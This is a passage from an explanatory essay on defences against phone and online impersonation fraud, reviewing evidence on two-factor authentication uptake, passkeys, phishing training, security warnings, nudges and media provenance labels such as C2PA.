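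The paper gives no click rates for these designs, but the sample sizes and test statistics allow estimates. The first name seems to have raised the rate from about 1.1% to 1.4%, and the grey button from about 1.7% to 1.9%. The same calculation fails for the blocking prompt, because its reported test statistic is some 200 times larger than a 22% increase on a rate near 1% could produce. There must be an error somewhere, so the effect in percentage points is unknown.

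After clicking, people still had to give a phone number or set up an app, and some presumably gave up, although every design that significantly raised clicks also raised the number who finished. Of those who finished, 95.2% still had 2FA on after 90 days, about 8% more than among people who had switched it on without a prompt. Both groups were self-selected, so this doesn't show that prompting makes people more likely to keep 2FA, but it does suggest that the prompts didn't push people into something they regretted.

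These gains were worth having for Facebook. Adding a first name is easy, and if 100 million people saw the prompt, it would bring in nearly 300,000 extra clicks. But more than 98 million of those people would still not have 2FA. Even if 1.4% of the remaining users enabled it each time they saw the prompt, Facebook would have to show the prompt about 50 times to reach half of them. That assumes nobody grows tired of it, and Golla and colleagues warn that people do.

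Contrary to a common assumption, older people in the experiments were more likely to click. On the standard prompt, each extra year of age raised the odds of clicking by about 2%, which would make a 60-year-old about 1.8 times as likely to click as a 30-year-old. CybSafe found a similar pattern, with 49% of baby boomers reporting that they used 2FA regularly, compared with 17% of Generation Z, who tended to call it unnecessary or inconvenient. The headline about the user's own protection helped older people less than younger ones, though it still seems to have helped them.

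### Switching it on for everyone

In 2021 Google began enrolling people in 2FA automatically instead of persuading them to opt in. It started with accounts that already had what 2FA needs, such as a recovery phone number, so most owners had nothing to set up. Owners could still switch it off. In February 2022 Google announced that it had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and had required 2 million YouTube creators to use 2FA. It said that account takeovers among these users had fallen by half.

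Google didn't explain how it calculated the fall, and it doesn't appear to have published how many people switched 2FA off or lost access to their accounts. But changing the default clearly extended 2FA's reach, adding 150 million people within months after ten years of offering it had brought in fewer than one user in ten.

Microsoft made a similar change for organisations. From October 2019, new customers of its business login service started with a package of protections, including 2FA, that administrators could turn off. In 2022 Microsoft began extending the package to older customers who had never changed their settings, a group with about 60 million accounts. It reported that organisations using the package suffered 80% fewer account compromises than its customers overall. Among customers who had to set up strong authentication themselves, only 22% had done so by the end of 2021.

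Microsoft has also made a much larger claim, which Golla and colleagues repeat, that 2FA can prevent 99.9% of account hacks. The figure comes from its observation that 99.9% of compromised accounts didn't have 2FA. That doesn't show what share of hacks 2FA prevents, because most accounts didn't have 2FA, whether or not they were compromised. In January 2020 about 11% of Microsoft's business accounts had it. The calculation used above for Japanese fraud victims, with v at 0.1% and p at 11%, gives a relative risk of 0.008, or a reduction of about 99%.

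This is still far more than the 50% that Google reported. People and companies that choose 2FA are likely to be careful in other ways, so the difference between accounts with and without it also reflects strong passwords and alert owners. Automatic enrolment includes people who wouldn't have bothered to turn 2FA on. Google was also already asking for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, so 2FA added less protection than it otherwise would have. Google's 50% is therefore the better guide for a government considering what a default might do for a whole population.

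A company that controls the default can also remove protection. In March 2023 Twitter stopped offering 2FA codes by text message to people who did not pay for a subscription. About three-quarters of its 2FA users had relied on text messages. They could use an authentication app instead, but they had to set it up themselves, and only one Twitter user in forty had ever set up any form of 2FA.

### Making it compulsory

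GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, required 2FA rather than just making it the default. A criminal who takes over one programmer's account can slip harmful code into software that millions of people use, so the risk extends beyond the account's owner. When the company announced in May 2022 that everyone who contributed code would need 2FA by the end of 2023, about 16.5% of its active users had it.

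GitHub introduced its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement in stages from March 2023. Each group of contributors got 45 days' notice and could then postpone enrolling for another week, after which GitHub withheld access until they enrolled. Nearly 95% of the contributors required to enrol in 2023 did so. GitHub had expected a large number of requests for help, but said that support tickets about 2FA fell, which it credited to designing and testing the process beforehand. It doesn't seem to have published the effect on account takeovers.

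Four weeks after people set up 2FA, GitHub asked them to use it, and anyone who couldn't was able to set it up again before being locked out. This automatic check is worth copying. Hany Farid's occasional quizzes are meant to serve the same purpose for a family code word.

GitHub's contributors are unusually good with computers and can't do their jobs without their accounts. Universities have made 2FA compulsory for students and staff of all kinds, so their experience gives a better idea of the trouble it causes. Golla and colleagues summarise several studies. A year after Brigham Young University introduced its requirement, half of the 4,275 people who answered a survey said they had been locked out of their account at least once. At Carnegie Mellon, people found 2FA annoying but fairly easy, and thought it made their accounts safer. Login records from two other American universities suggest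 that 2FA took the average user tens of minutes a year, and that about one attempt in twenty failed, mostly because people gave up or mistyped a code.

Being locked out of an account is usually an irritation for a student, but it may be an emergency for someone who can't reach their bank account or benefits. The same failure rate could therefore be acceptable at a university and unacceptable at a bank or benefits agency.

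Requiring people to use 2FA in one place may make them more likely to use it elsewhere, but probably not by much. *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of compulsory 2FA at a university, asked 57 people whether it had led them to adopt 2FA on accounts outside the university. Seventeen said yes and 40 said no. The paper concludes that most people tolerate 2FA when they must but are not inclined to adopt it voluntarily. That is too gloomy, because 38 of the 57 already used some other form of 2FA, and many of those who said no may have had little left to adopt. Seventeen is also a respectable share for a rule that wasn't meant to change what people did elsewhere.

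Facebook eventually used both persuasion and compulsion to get people whom hackers were especially likely to target, such as journalists, activists and officials, to use two-factor authentication (2FA) through its Facebook Protect programme. The Record's *1.5 million users joined Facebook Protect since September* reports that nearly 950,000 of the accounts in the programme were new to 2FA. Users could enrol by pressing a button, without supplying documents. In March 2022 some people who had missed the deadline were locked out of their accounts. Several had seen Facebook's email telling them to enrol but ignored it because it looked like phishing.

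The European Union has the broadest requirement. Since September 2019, its payment rules have required "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments and for online access to bank accounts, although regulators gave online shops until the end of 2020 to comply. Customers must supply two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Exemptions include many payments under €30 and payments the bank judges to be low-risk. Customers can't opt out, so uptake depends only on whether banks and shops comply.

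Card fraud fell as the rule took effect. The European Central Bank put it at 0.036% of the value of card payments in 2019 and 0.028% in 2021, then the lowest share since its records began. The pandemic changed how people shopped over the same period, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the rule. In 2024 the bank and the European Banking Authority also reported less fraud on payments with strong authentication than on those without it, especially for cards. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply, though payments abroad would probably be riskier anyway.

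The complaints came from people the designers hadn't considered, such as those who can't receive a code by text because they have no mobile phone or no signal at home. Britain, which adopted the same rules before leaving the EU, told its banks to offer methods that don't depend on a mobile. Golla and colleagues similarly object that the European approach burdens people who are less confident with technology.

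Strong authentication also does not stop authorised payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives the account's owner into paying, because it only confirms that the owner is making the payment. If a fake police officer persuades a woman to move her savings to a "safe account", she will enter her password and approve the transfer with her fingerprint, and every check will pass. As stolen passwords and card numbers become less useful, criminals have more reason to talk people into paying.

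### Passkeys

Impersonators can also trick people into giving up the codes. A caller posing as the bank's fraud team can type a customer's stolen password into the bank's website, wait for the code to arrive on her phone, and ask her to read it out. With a good voice clone, he could pose as her son and say he needs the code to get back into a shared account. Golla and colleagues point out that any code a person types in can be phished this way, whether it comes by text, email or app.

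Passkeys let people log in without a code. When someone creates a passkey, their device makes a pair of matching digital keys, gives one to the website and keeps the other. To log in, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses its key to answer a challenge from the website, which it does only for the genuine site. The owner never sees the key, so she cannot read it out to a caller.

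In early 2017, Google began giving its staff physical security keys, small devices that work on the same principle. By mid-2018 it had recorded no successful phishing attack on any of its more than 85,000 employees. But the keys cost money and are easy to lose. According to Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance, only 5% of Americans who use 2FA have one. A passkey can provide similar protection on a phone the person already owns.

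A passkey is also less work than the password it replaces. Google made passkeys the default option for personal accounts in October 2023, and since May 2025 Microsoft has set up new personal accounts without a password. Microsoft said that about 98% of attempts to sign in with a passkey succeeded, compared with 32% for passwords. The password figure must include many attempts by criminals, so the improvement for honest users is smaller than the gap between the two figures.

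Passkeys have spread quickly since they became available in 2022. In May 2025, a third of Americans who used 2FA said they had one, or about 27% of all adults. Some may have meant the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks their phone. But even if the true figure was half as high, passkeys had spread further in three years than 2FA did on Google in its first seven.

Passkeys have caused confusion of their own. Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance describe passkeys created on an Apple device that don't work on an Android phone, and companies that accept passkeys in one app or country but not another. The industry is introducing a standard for moving passkeys between systems, which Apple supports from iOS 26. In 2025 the head of the FIDO Alliance, the body behind passkeys, expected these problems to take another couple of years to resolve.

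Account recovery is a more lasting problem. People lose phones, and every service needs some way to let them back in, such as a printed code, another device or a conversation with the help desk. A criminal who can't phish the passkey will try the help desk instead. Persuading its staff to switch off 2FA is already a known attack, and voice cloning makes it easier. As logins get stronger, an account's safety depends more on how well staff can check who is calling.

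### What a phone call between relatives lacks

The clearest lesson for impersonation is to put less effort into persuasion and more into defaults. Some defences could spread the way Google's 2FA did. For example, a feature like Starling's call-status message can reach every customer with the bank's app without their having to do anything.

A family code word can't spread this way, because no company can make relatives give the word before they talk, as Google could require a second proof before letting people into their accounts. A phone maker could at most prompt people to agree on a code word, perhaps when they add an emergency contact, and the Facebook experiments suggest that few would respond to a prompt alone.

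People also log in often. Someone who enters a code once a week practises 52 times a year, and quickly finds out if the phone number on file is wrong. Most people will rarely or never get a fake emergency call, so they don't get this kind of practice with a code word.

The largest difference is who makes the decision. With 2FA, the website requires the second proof every time and blocks the login if it is wrong, whatever excuse the person gives. During a call from a supposed kidnapper, the frightened parent has to ask for the proof and reject the caller's story if it is wrong.

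## Phishing training, security warnings and nudges

Employers have spent years trying to teach staff to do what that parent must do, which is to stop and check while somebody is deceiving them. Most of this training uses email. In a phishing simulation, a company sends its staff a fake scam message, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains what they missed. The company records who clicked, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do.

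### Training people with fake attacks

The best trial of this method took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulations in which 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month. The organisation had divided them at random into five groups of about 3,950. When employees clicked, one group saw a page of general tips and another saw a page of tips about that particular email. Two more groups got interactive questions, one general set and one specific to the email. The control group saw only an error message.

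Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. The trained column here averages the four training groups for six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
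|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |

All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, much of it about this kind of deception. People who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

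The 1.7 points understate the training's effect on people who saw it. Only people who clicked got the training page, about one in ten in a typical month. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, so on average perhaps 30% of the trained groups had seen a training page before the next email arrived. If the whole benefit came from them, their click rate fell by nearly 6 points. Most of them had barely looked at the page, since over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds and people completed only 24% of them.

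People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who were given one but didn't finish it. Those who finish may simply be more careful to begin with, although Ho and colleagues found no such advantage among people who finished the static pages. A national campaign is likely to get even less attention than an employer does.

Training can also backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months to more than 14,000 employees of a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. When employees in one half of the group fell for an email, they were sent to a voluntary training page. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Assuming everyone received all eight emails, that is about 4.6 and 3.7 dangerous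 actions per 100 emails. Of the people who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe.

A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024), found that training helped slightly. But Ho and colleagues point out that people who got only an email warning of consequences for failing again did just as well. The useful part of the training may be the reminder that phishing exists, and a one-sentence message could provide that.

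Some studies report much larger gains. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits training with a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. It bases this on a downward trend over the year, which is weak evidence when one email can fool fifteen times as many people as another. More usefully, it reports that new employees, who were under 10% of the workforce during hiring periods, accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. People who have just joined a company, or just opened a bank account, don't yet know what a normal request looks like.

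Lain and colleagues had more success with a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a fake email came within five minutes of its arrival, and people kept reporting throughout the 15 months. The researchers would expect at least one report within five minutes if 100 people in a company received the same phishing email, early enough to delete it from other inboxes before some colleagues clicked. Telephone companies could similarly use reports of scam calls to block a number before it reaches most of its targets, though fraudsters can easily change numbers.

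### Short lessons and games against fraud

Lessons work better when people complete them, at least for a while. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, gave each person in a representative sample of 1,976 American adults either a three-minute video about investment fraud, the same information as text, or nothing. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest in several schemes, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating for the fraudulent schemes was 5.4 in the control group, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text.

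Six months later the benefit of a single lesson had gone. The control group averaged 5.8, and people who had seen the video or text once averaged 5.7 and 5.6, differences small enough to be chance. A random half of the people who had received a lesson also got a reminder after three months, in the format they hadn't seen. They averaged 5.2, so the reminder preserved about a quarter of the original effect for another three months.

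The lessons also did not help the people who arguably needed them most, the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. The reminder had almost no effect on this group, and those who received only the text were less worried about losing money in the fraudulent schemes than similar people who received nothing. A leaflet sent to every home could have the same weakness.

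Training games are meant to help people remember the lesson by letting them practise. They are often based on inoculation, the idea from psychology that showing people a weakened version of a trick and explaining how it works helps them resist the real one later. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a 15-minute mobile game with 3,000 people in India. Players met scammers who claimed authority, rushed them or started with a small request, and then learned the name of the trick. They got better at spotting scams in a ten-question test than people who had watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game.

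Roy and colleagues report that the gain was still there 21 days later. But they re-tested only the players and the people who had watched the videos, not the third group, so some of the lasting gain could come from having taken much the same test before. The effect of Ofcom's romance-scam game also lasted, for four weeks, which supports the idea that the effects of practice last longer than those of a slogan. Neither game had players talk on the phone to someone who was frightening them.

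*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports the trial closest to a real telephone scam, involving 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers rang them and either warned them about one type of fraud, warned them about a different type, or asked them about television. Two or four weeks later, someone rang again and tried the first type of fraud on them. Both warnings helped, and the warning about the same fraud produced more outright refusals. However, its effect seemed to fade over time, while the effect of the warning about a different fraud did not.

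This favours teaching a rule that covers many scam stories, such as calling back, over describing the latest one. Japanese police have had to update their descriptions of the stories for twenty years, from sons with lost bags to sons with share dividends, but their advice to call the son's old number has stayed the same.

A common worry is that lessons make people distrust everyone. In both the American and Indian trials, people became warier of genuine offers straight after the lesson, but this had worn off by the follow-up. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) found that well-timed lessons increased trust in digital financial services among small businesses in Nigeria.

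### Why people stop noticing warnings

People don't have to remember a lesson if a warning appears at the moment of danger. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, some employees saw a warning above the fake emails that they looked suspicious. Employees without a warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a longer one that listed reasons. If the three groups were the same size, the short warning cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from about 7.6% of emails to 2.5%. The difference between the short and long warnings could be due to chance.

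People stop noticing a warning they see often, a process called habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, measured it with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. They then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps request. By the end, according to a Fox School of Business article about the research, also titled *Tuning out security warnings*, 55% of people who always saw the same design were still acting safely, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing appearance.

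The longest record of this problem comes from web browsers. An encrypted website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the browser shows a warning if the proof fails. The warning can mean that an impostor has intercepted the connection, but usually the site's owner has just let the certificate expire. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. People had learned to click through the warnings because they had seen nothing bad happen when they did.

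In 2014, Google's Chrome team tried to fix the browser's SSL warning. They replaced the technical terms with simple language, added a bright blue button that led back to safety, and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a field experiment. After Google released the new version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

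The new wording accounted for almost none of this change. Felt's slides on the experiment show that only 32% of users heeded a version with the new text but without the new visual emphasis. Surveys found that people understood the new text little better than the old. Users went back to safety because the page made that the easiest choice. A bank could apply the same principle by putting a large "Stop and call us" button on a doubtful payment and making the option to continue harder to find.

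Warnings also became more useful as website owners adopted encryption. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that the share of pages people opened in Chrome over encrypted connections rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by around 2020. In 2015, a warning before every unencrypted page would have interrupted people constantly. By 2025, when Google tested such warnings for public websites, the median user saw fewer than one a week.

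Google had offered this warning as an option since 2022 and switched it on for all Chrome users in October 2026, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for sites a user has already approved. The order of events matters for telephone calls too, because people will learn to ignore an "unverified caller" label if most hospitals and schools still make unverified calls.

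### Warnings before a payment

Banks also show warnings before customers send money, but published trials of these warnings with real customers are hard to find. Banks could easily run such trials, since an app can show different warnings to random groups and record who cancels. They have reason to keep the results private, because fraudsters would also read them.

Habituation is a severe problem here because so few payments are fraudulent. Suppose one payment in 20,000 is a scam. A person who makes ten payments a week and sees a warning on every one would, on average, see warnings for 38 years before one of those payments was a scam. A bank therefore needs to save its strongest warning for payments that look unusual, such as a large first transfer to a new account while the customer is on a call.

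Even a well-timed warning may fail if the fraudster is still on the line. He can tell the customer beforehand that a warning will appear, that it is routine, and which reason for the payment to select. When the warning appears as he predicted, he becomes more believable. In 2018 Fiona Philipp, a British customer of Barclays, sent £700,000 to accounts that fraudsters controlled. A question from a person is usually more effective than a message on a screen, but when the bank rang her before making the payments, she confirmed them because she believed she was helping an investigation.

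Coaching would also make an ordinary experiment exaggerate the benefit of a warning. Suppose a warning stops 40% of victims who act alone but only 5% of those a fraudster is coaching. In a test on volunteers with no coach, the warning would appear to stop 40%. If fraudsters coach 70% of real victims, it would stop 15.5% of all victims (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%). A fair test needs an actor on the telephone who tries to talk the volunteer past the warning.

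Some designs should work better than others when a fraudster is coaching the customer. The fraudster has already given the customer an answer to "Could this be a scam?" A warning such as "If someone has told you how to answer these questions, that person is a criminal" should work better because it describes what is happening to the customer, and the fraudster can't easily make it untrue. A delay can also help, though a patient fraudster may keep calling until it ends.

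### How much nudges achieve

A nudge, such as a reminder or a redesigned screen, changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or changing its price. Governments like nudges because they are cheap. Researchers have tested hundreds of them, in areas such as saving and diet, but disagree sharply about their average effect.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined over 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people doing something from 20% to about 34%. But trials that find no effect are less likely to be written up or published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias in the same data, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04.

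| Estimate of the average nudge | Effect in standard deviations | A 20% take-up rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 34% |
| Maier and colleagues, top of the plausible range | 0.14 | 24% |
| Maier and colleagues, best estimate | 0.04 | 21% |

The title of the second paper is too strong. The correction relies on guesses about unpublished studies, and Maier and colleagues also found that results varied widely between nudges. The average effect could be near zero even if some nudges work well and many do nothing.

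For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records, including any disappointing trials, of two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, emails and forms for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17% to nearly 19%. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, in which only a large effect is likely to be statistically significant.

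The better forecast for a government planning a campaign is 1.4 percentage points. It is also closer to Facebook's result, where the best headline for two-factor authentication added a third of a percentage point. Such gains can be worth having when a letter is going out anyway, but they can't raise a defence's adoption from 7% of households to a majority.

The trials in *RCTs to Scale* included hardly any defaults, which work differently from other nudges. A reminder has to reach people, catch their attention and persuade them to act, and some people drop out at each stage. A default protects even people who never noticed there was a choice. The effect of a reminder also fades, as in the investment-fraud trial, whereas a default stays until someone changes it. In the corrected data, changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, still had the largest average effect, but the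 estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Google's automatic enrolment of 150 million people is stronger evidence than that average because the change is visible without a meta-analysis.

### Minutes spent and losses avoided

The phishing trials cast doubt on experts' tendency to blame laziness or carelessness when people ignore their advice. At UC San Diego Health, people clicked on about 13% of the fake emails. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each one, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once in eight months. The actual figure was 56%, so some people were more careful than others, but much of the difference between those who clicked and those who didn't was luck. Hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and then fell for the eighth.

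Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a stronger case for the user. He argued that ignoring security advice is often rational, because following it costs everyone time, while only the few who would have become victims benefit. Advice is worth following only if:

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of being a victim × harm to a victim

If an attack hits 1% of people a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that prevents every attack saves time overall only if following it takes each person less than one second a day. Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each person online. At the minimum wage, that was worth less than three minutes of a person's time per year, yet experts were telling people to inspect every web address they visited. He also counted 51 security tips from a single US government agency, most with at least a page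 of explanation.

Banks usually refunded phishing victims, which made following the advice even less worthwhile for customers. People tricked into making a payment have often had to bear the loss, so they have more reason to guard against impersonation than against phishing.

The same calculation gives very different results for code words and callbacks. Here it uses the American losses reported for 2025, a population of about 270 million adults, and Herley's value of $14.50 an hour for people's time. The shares of losses prevented are invented, and generous to the code word.

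| | Code word | Callback rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reported losses it is aimed at | $5 million (AI distress calls) | $3.5 billion (all imposter scams) |
| Share prevented if everyone uses it | 100% | 25% |
| Saving per adult per year | 2 cents | $3.24 |
| Time worth that amount | 5 seconds | 13 minutes |
| The same if true losses are four times as high | 18 seconds | 54 minutes |

If a family code word takes each person ten minutes to agree, lasts five years and needs two minutes of practice a year, it takes four minutes per person a year, nearly fifty times what the reported losses justify. Even if true losses were 25 times the reported figure, the highest multiple in Ben Winters's testimony to the Senate, the code word would be worth just under two minutes a year. Code words would be worth the average adult's time only if they prevented about $260 million in losses a year.

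The callback rule does much better, as long as people don't apply it to every call. If a check takes five minutes, including time on hold, reported losses justify two or three checks a year, and losses four times as high would justify about ten. That is enough to cover unexpected requests for money or account details, but not every call from an unknown number.

The sum doesn't count the distress of believing for five and a half hours that a kidnapper has your daughter. It also treats 270 million people losing two cents each as no better than a thousand families losing $5,000 each, although people buy insurance because they would rather pay a little than risk losing a lot. The $5 million excludes cases in which nobody noticed the AI, and calls from human impostors, whom a code word would also stop. Some families enjoy the conversation, so for them the ten minutes aren't a loss.

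These objections are good reasons for a worried family to agree on a code word, but weaker reasons for a government to ask every household to do the same. Herley recommends aiming advice at the people most at risk, which here would mean grandparents and their families.

Frightening advice can also persuade people that nothing will help. Herley gives the example of a claim that an unprotected computer would be infected within 12 minutes, which might make its owner wonder why they should bother with basic precautions. Campaigns that say three seconds of audio is enough to copy anyone's voice risk encouraging the same fatalism. An advertisement that plays a convincing clone of a son's voice should therefore also show the scam failing when his mother hangs up, rings him and he answers.

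Banks can also make this advice quicker to follow. Most of the five minutes a callback takes is spent waiting for someone to answer, so if a bank answers within a minute, it is worthwhile for its customers to check several times as often.

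## Provenance checks on media and telephone calls

Software can check the origin of a picture, recording or call in a fraction of a second. Some of these provenance checks require no action from the public. For example, a telephone network can block a call with a false number before the phone rings. Other checks display a small label on a screen, which helps only the people who notice it and know what it means.

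### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for pictures, video and recorded sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), its records, called Content Credentials, should let people quickly find out who created a file, whether AI was involved, and whether anyone edited it afterwards.

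When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, its software writes a record, called a manifest, with details such as the device and the time. The manifest also includes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the picture that would change if the picture did. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret digital key and attaches a certificate that links the key to the manufacturer. If the owner later crops the picture in a program that also supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry. AI image generators follow the same steps, except that the manifest lists AI as the picture's origin.

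When someone uploads the file to a social network, the network's software can check the signatures and show a label, or an icon that opens the full record. It can also ignore the manifest or strip it out. *Durable Content Credentials How Provenance Survives Metadata Stripping*, a guide from the software company SoftwareSeni, explains that networks routinely delete all the hidden data in uploaded files, and lists Facebook, Instagram, X and WhatsApp among them. WhatsApp matters most for impersonation, because fake kidnappers send doctored photographs to families in private messages.

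A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the record and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file, but not that the picture is true. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people should trust signed content only as far as they trust the signer. A missing signature shows even less, since almost every genuine picture lacks one. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* cites a Reuters Institute figure that fewer than 1% of published news images and videos carry C2PA data.

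The system also has technical weaknesses. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker could replace the timestamp on a signed picture without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, so the researchers could change a photograph's recorded location, and a C2PA-certified checking tool displayed the false one. Signatures can also expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

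The most serious problem is that checking tools often ignore whether a certificate has been revoked. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified tool still showed the signature as valid and another showed it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

Both reports come from interested parties, since Krawetz has designed a competing system and Microsoft helped found C2PA, but they agree on a good deal. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but not yet fit for journalism or legal evidence, and Young and colleagues accept that an ordinary offline camera can't produce a trustworthy record without built-in secure hardware.

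### Watermarks

An AI company can also put a watermark in everything its generator makes. Visible watermarks are logos or captions. Invisible ones are patterns of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that a detector can find but people can't perceive. Content Credentials are stored alongside the picture in the file, so a screenshot doesn't keep them, whereas a robust watermark is part of the picture and often survives copying. But a watermark may hold little more than a tracking number, and its detector can make mistakes.

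Young and colleagues recommend using both a watermark and a signed manifest, so that if a platform strips out the manifest, the watermark's number can be used to find it. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies, describes a version that adds fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from the picture itself and looks up in a database, so the file needs no mark.

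A determined criminal can get round all of these measures. Tools for removing the visible watermark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 spread widely online in October 2025, and Young and colleagues cite research that removed invisible watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality. Marking therefore works best on the large amount of AI material whose makers aren't hiding anything. Signatures are more useful to an institution that wants to prove a video of its chief executive is real.

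### What the platforms label

Signing has spread furthest among companies whose products make images. Google's Pixel 10 and several Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras support it. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the company's marketing applications attach credentials to AI content automatically, and customers can't turn this off. OpenAI and Google also attach credentials to the output of their generators.

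Social networks have been less consistent. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter at Indicator, which covers digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. He posted them on five networks in early 2026. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, explains some of the results.

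| Platform | AI posts it labelled | Whose marks it missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Meta's, among others |
| TikTok | About a third | Meta's, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Apparently OpenAI's and Google's |

OpenAI and Google wrote C2PA manifests, but in different versions of the standard. Meta used an unsigned tag devised by IPTC. LinkedIn's software read the manifests and ignored the tag. Pinterest's software read the tag and OpenAI's manifests but couldn't interpret Google's. The two networks got the same score by reading different sets of marks, and a network that combined their methods would have labelled almost everything. These were also easy cases, because nobody had tried to remove the marks.

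In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found labels on only 169 of 516 AI posts (33%). Every network except Instagram had improved by March. TikTok has now labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, but nobody knows how many AI videos it has missed, so the share it labels is unknown.

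IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the tag and the manifest. Young and colleagues are wary of unsigned tags because anyone can edit them. I think IPTC is right about labels that read "made with AI", since honest users have little reason to fake them and reading both formats would close most of the gap. But an unsigned tag is no evidence that a camera took the picture, because a fraudster would add one.

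### How viewers respond to labels

There seem to be no published figures on how many people notice Content Credentials in an ordinary feed or open them to read the record, though social networks could count the clicks. Experiments tend to put the label where participants can hardly miss it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) showed people each face for four seconds, and notes that they would look at a picture in a feed for less time.

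When people do read the record, it can help them spot deceptive media. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues showed provenance information to 595 social media users in the United States and Britain. It often made them doubt deceptive pictures and videos, especially if the record showed that somebody had combined several images. But incomplete or invalid records also led them to disbelieve some honest ones. An expired certificate, like the one on the Arizona picture, could likewise lead people to disbelieve a genuine photograph.

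Labels are also easy to misunderstand. Meta's first label, "Made with AI", appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and photographers complained. In 2024 the company changed it to "AI info", which is less likely to be wrong but gives viewers little idea of what the AI did. Young and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this confusion by making real content look synthetic. To discredit a genuine video, someone could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool and let the platform label it.

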